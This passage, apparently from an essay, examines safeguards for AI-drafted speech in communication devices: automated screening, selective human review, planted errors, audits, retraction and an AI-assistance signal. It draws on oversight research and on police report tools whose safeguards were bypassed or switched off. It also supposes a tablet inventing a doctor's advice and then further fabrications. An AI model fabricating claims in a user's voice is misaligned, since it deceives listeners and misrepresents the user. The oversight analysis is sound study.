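A second program could check each draft before the user sees it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in its experiment, but the programmer Simon Willison notes that it missed the other 11 percent.

The main objection to using such a check for speech is that it cannot determine what the speaker means. A command that deletes someone's files is dangerous whoever approves it, but "Yes please, bring the car round" is wrong only if the speaker doesn't want a lift. The check can only compare the draft with other evidence, such as the transcript or the word the user typed. It could flag a draft that accepts a lift when the user typed "walk", or a dose that differs from the one in a patient's records.

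If the program also used his past messages as evidence, it would be most likely to flag sentences unlike him, such as those that express a change of mind or make a new kind of joke. It should therefore warn him about a draft rather than block it. Screening would also make his job harder, because it would remove the faults an outsider could spot and leave those only he could recognize, and he might check less carefully because faults had become rarer.

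Another option is to save careful human review for consequential statements. Under the reviewer-capacity model, this could help by keeping the reviewer fresh, and some reviewers prefer it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. The experts often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. These findings reflect the experts' impressions and don't measure how many errors they caught.

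*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes a way to measure where review helps. AI agents handled customer-service requests in a benchmark, and each action they proposed was randomly sent to review or run directly. The researchers could then estimate how reviewing each type of action affected the final result. If its user agreed, a speech device could likewise ask her to confirm a random sample of sentences a second time, and count her later corrections. But a conversation has no equivalent of the benchmark's score for whether each task succeeded.

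Deciding which statements are consequential is difficult. For software, designers can look for actions that nobody can undo. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, only a tiny fraction of the assistant's actions, such as sending messages to outsiders, are irreversible. By that test, every spoken sentence would need careful review. A draft's wording is also an unreliable guide, because "No" is a trivial answer to an offer of tea but a serious one to a nurse's question about allergies.

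People may also relax the rules. Draft One's default settings block drafts for felonies and arrests, but Stanley reports that Axon executives said agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions".

A speech device could preserve the user's consent by keeping one approval tap for every sentence, and add a second check for sentences about health, money or promises. This is untested, and the second check would delay the reply whenever the software mistook a remark for a serious one.

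A gate could go further by having the man approve a plan or topic, such as "turn down the lift kindly", and letting the tablet choose the words for several turns. This would save him a lot of time. AAC users who tried joke-making tools liked directing the model toward a remark, but they still chose the joke before the device spoke it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent proceeds without their input at each step, and that an unnoticed error can spread to later steps. If the tablet falsely told his sister that a doctor had advised walking, she would ask about the doctor, and the tablet might invent that answer too.

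### Planted errors and audits

Planted errors can also serve as a safeguard in routine use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that reviewers who miss them could be given a break, a different task or more training. Draft One already has an optional setting that plants obvious errors after an officer inserts the draft into the report. One of Axon's examples is an international spy network that turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". If the department has turned the setting on, the officer can't submit the report until he removes the errors.

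Few departments seem to have wanted the feature that inserts errors, at least at first. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying, "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn’t use it." The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) reports that a bug let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports on at least three occasions. Stanley's group and EFF both oppose police use of AI-written reports. Axon's guide gives no figures on whether the inserted errors help officers find real ones, and there appears to be no published test.

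Planting absurd sentences in drafts may not help reviewers much. An officer can spot a planted sentence about squirrels while skimming and still miss a wrong street name. Officers may even learn to look only for absurd sentences. Realistic errors would be a better test, but they would do more harm if another bug let one through.

Planted errors could still give reviewers feedback, which they seldom get. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to tell AI-written texts from human ones. Immediate feedback made them more accurate and better at judging their own ability. Without it, people made the most errors when they felt most confident. Telling who wrote a text is a different task from finding its mistakes, so these results may not apply to reviewers.

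Planting errors in a disabled person's own speech raises a separate ethical problem, because the device would deliberately offer her words she doesn't mean. If she missed them, her listener would take them as hers. Testing a police officer this way may be justified by his duty to the people who will rely on his report, but a woman chatting with her sister has no duty to prove that she is paying attention. She also can't switch to another way of speaking during the test, and each planted error takes time she needs for her reply.

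The device could intercept a planted error before speaking it, as Draft One does before submission. That would protect the listener but still interrupt the user's conversation. Her record of missed errors could also be used against her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that employers could reuse such data to judge performance, and a relative or an institution might use it to question a disabled person's competence. A practice mode that never speaks to anyone would avoid most of these problems if she chose to use it and kept the results herself. Without even that, she would have no good way to learn how often she misses errors.

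The results would be rough. If she caught 18 of 30 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. The results would also reflect her performance in practice sessions, which may be better than in conversation.

An audit examines outputs after the reviewer has approved them, so it takes no time during the conversation, but it requires a record of what the AI wrote. In 2025, EFF found that Draft One's original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said that this was by design, to avoid "disclosure headaches". The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed a statement, but not what the officer had changed. Axon's 2026 guide describes a newer setting that keeps the original draft, but it is off by default, and the intermediate edits are still lost.

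An auditor with the original draft, the final report and the recording could calculate a real catch rate. The equivalent for speech would be a log of the transcript, the drafts and the sentence the user approved. Only the user could say which drafts misrepresented her, and she might not remember. The log could also inhibit her, as logging did the researcher who stopped gossiping with his doorman. She should be able to pause it, delete from it and decide who sees it. Reviewing 20 sentences at the end of a week might be enough to show her, for example, that the device often gets names wrong.

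### Correction after speech

Rainey, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, recommend that users of speech BCIs be able to halt the device and retract what it has said. A simple way to retract a sentence is a button that makes the device immediately say "Sorry, that's not what I meant." The user would still have to compose the correction, but his sister would wait instead of fetching the car. The button adds no delay to sentences he doesn't retract, and hearing a sentence aloud gives him another chance to notice a mistake.

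Retraction works only if the user notices the error, and it can't undo an insult. Rainey and colleagues warn that listeners may take faulty speech as the user's own even when the user has a robust way to retract it. The researchers propose these controls but don't test them.

A signal that a sentence was AI-assisted, such as a tone or a light, would let the listener do some of the checking. Listeners probably can't tell without one. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies, and 17 of them reported a lack of confidence that people detect AI content better than chance. In one study, people warned that they might be talking to a chatbot judged correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for people who weren't warned.

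A sentence that a person has chosen and approved differs from a chatbot's. A tone would show the listener that AI was involved, but not whether it supplied one word or twenty, or how carefully the user checked them. It might also lead listeners to discount everything the user says. The tone makes most sense when a listener is about to act on the answer, and the user should decide when to turn it on.

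### Casual talk and a medical decision

The table applies these changes to the lunch conversation and to an appointment where a doctor asks a woman whether she wants an operation. The last two columns are judgments, since no study has compared these arrangements.

| Change | Evidence so far | At lunch | Medical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading doubtful words | Tested on code; depends on how the software chooses the words | Probably too distracting | Useful for names and numbers |
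| Showing what the system heard | In products, effect unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Shorter drafts | Proposed | Yes | Yes, with one claim in each |
| Own answer first | Tested on other decisions; reduces reliance on bad advice | One tap | A few typed words |
| Giving a reason | Proposed | No | Only for the decision itself |
| Breaks or rotation | Proposed | No | Postpone the decision if she is tired |
| Automatic screening | Tested on software commands | Warn about contradictions | Also compare facts with her records |
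| Extra review for serious statements | Preferred by some reviewers; untested for speech | Rarely needed | Yes |
| Approving a topic only | Proposed | For light conversation, if he wants it | No |
| Planted errors | In a police product, effect unknown | No | Only in practice beforehand |
| Audit | Proposed for speech | Occasionally, by the user | The doctor and the woman check the written record |
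| Quick retraction | Proposed | Yes | Yes, before anyone acts |
| AI-assistance signal | Untested for approved speech | No | If she wants it |

At lunch, the man needs to answer within a few seconds, and a mistake will usually lead to nothing worse than a short drive he didn't want. He can tap "no" while the model is writing, glance at its transcript of what was said, and approve the draft "No thanks". If he picks the wrong draft, he can press the retraction button before his sister reaches the door.

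The doctor can wait, so the woman can type "not yet" before any draft appears. At 10 words a minute, this takes 12 seconds. Suppose the model then offers "Not yet. I'm worried about the anesthetic." The first sentence matches what she typed, but the second is a guess. If the device lets her approve each sentence separately, she can give her answer without adding a worry she may not have.

The doctor should then confirm the patient's answer with questions that need opposite replies, such as "Would you like to wait?" and "Should I book it now?" If she says yes to both, he knows something has gone wrong, and he has found out without misstating what she said. She should reply with plain "yes" and "no" buttons, because a model that drafts from the earlier conversation could repeat its first mistake in each confirmation, and the doctor would hear a consistent answer that she never meant to give.
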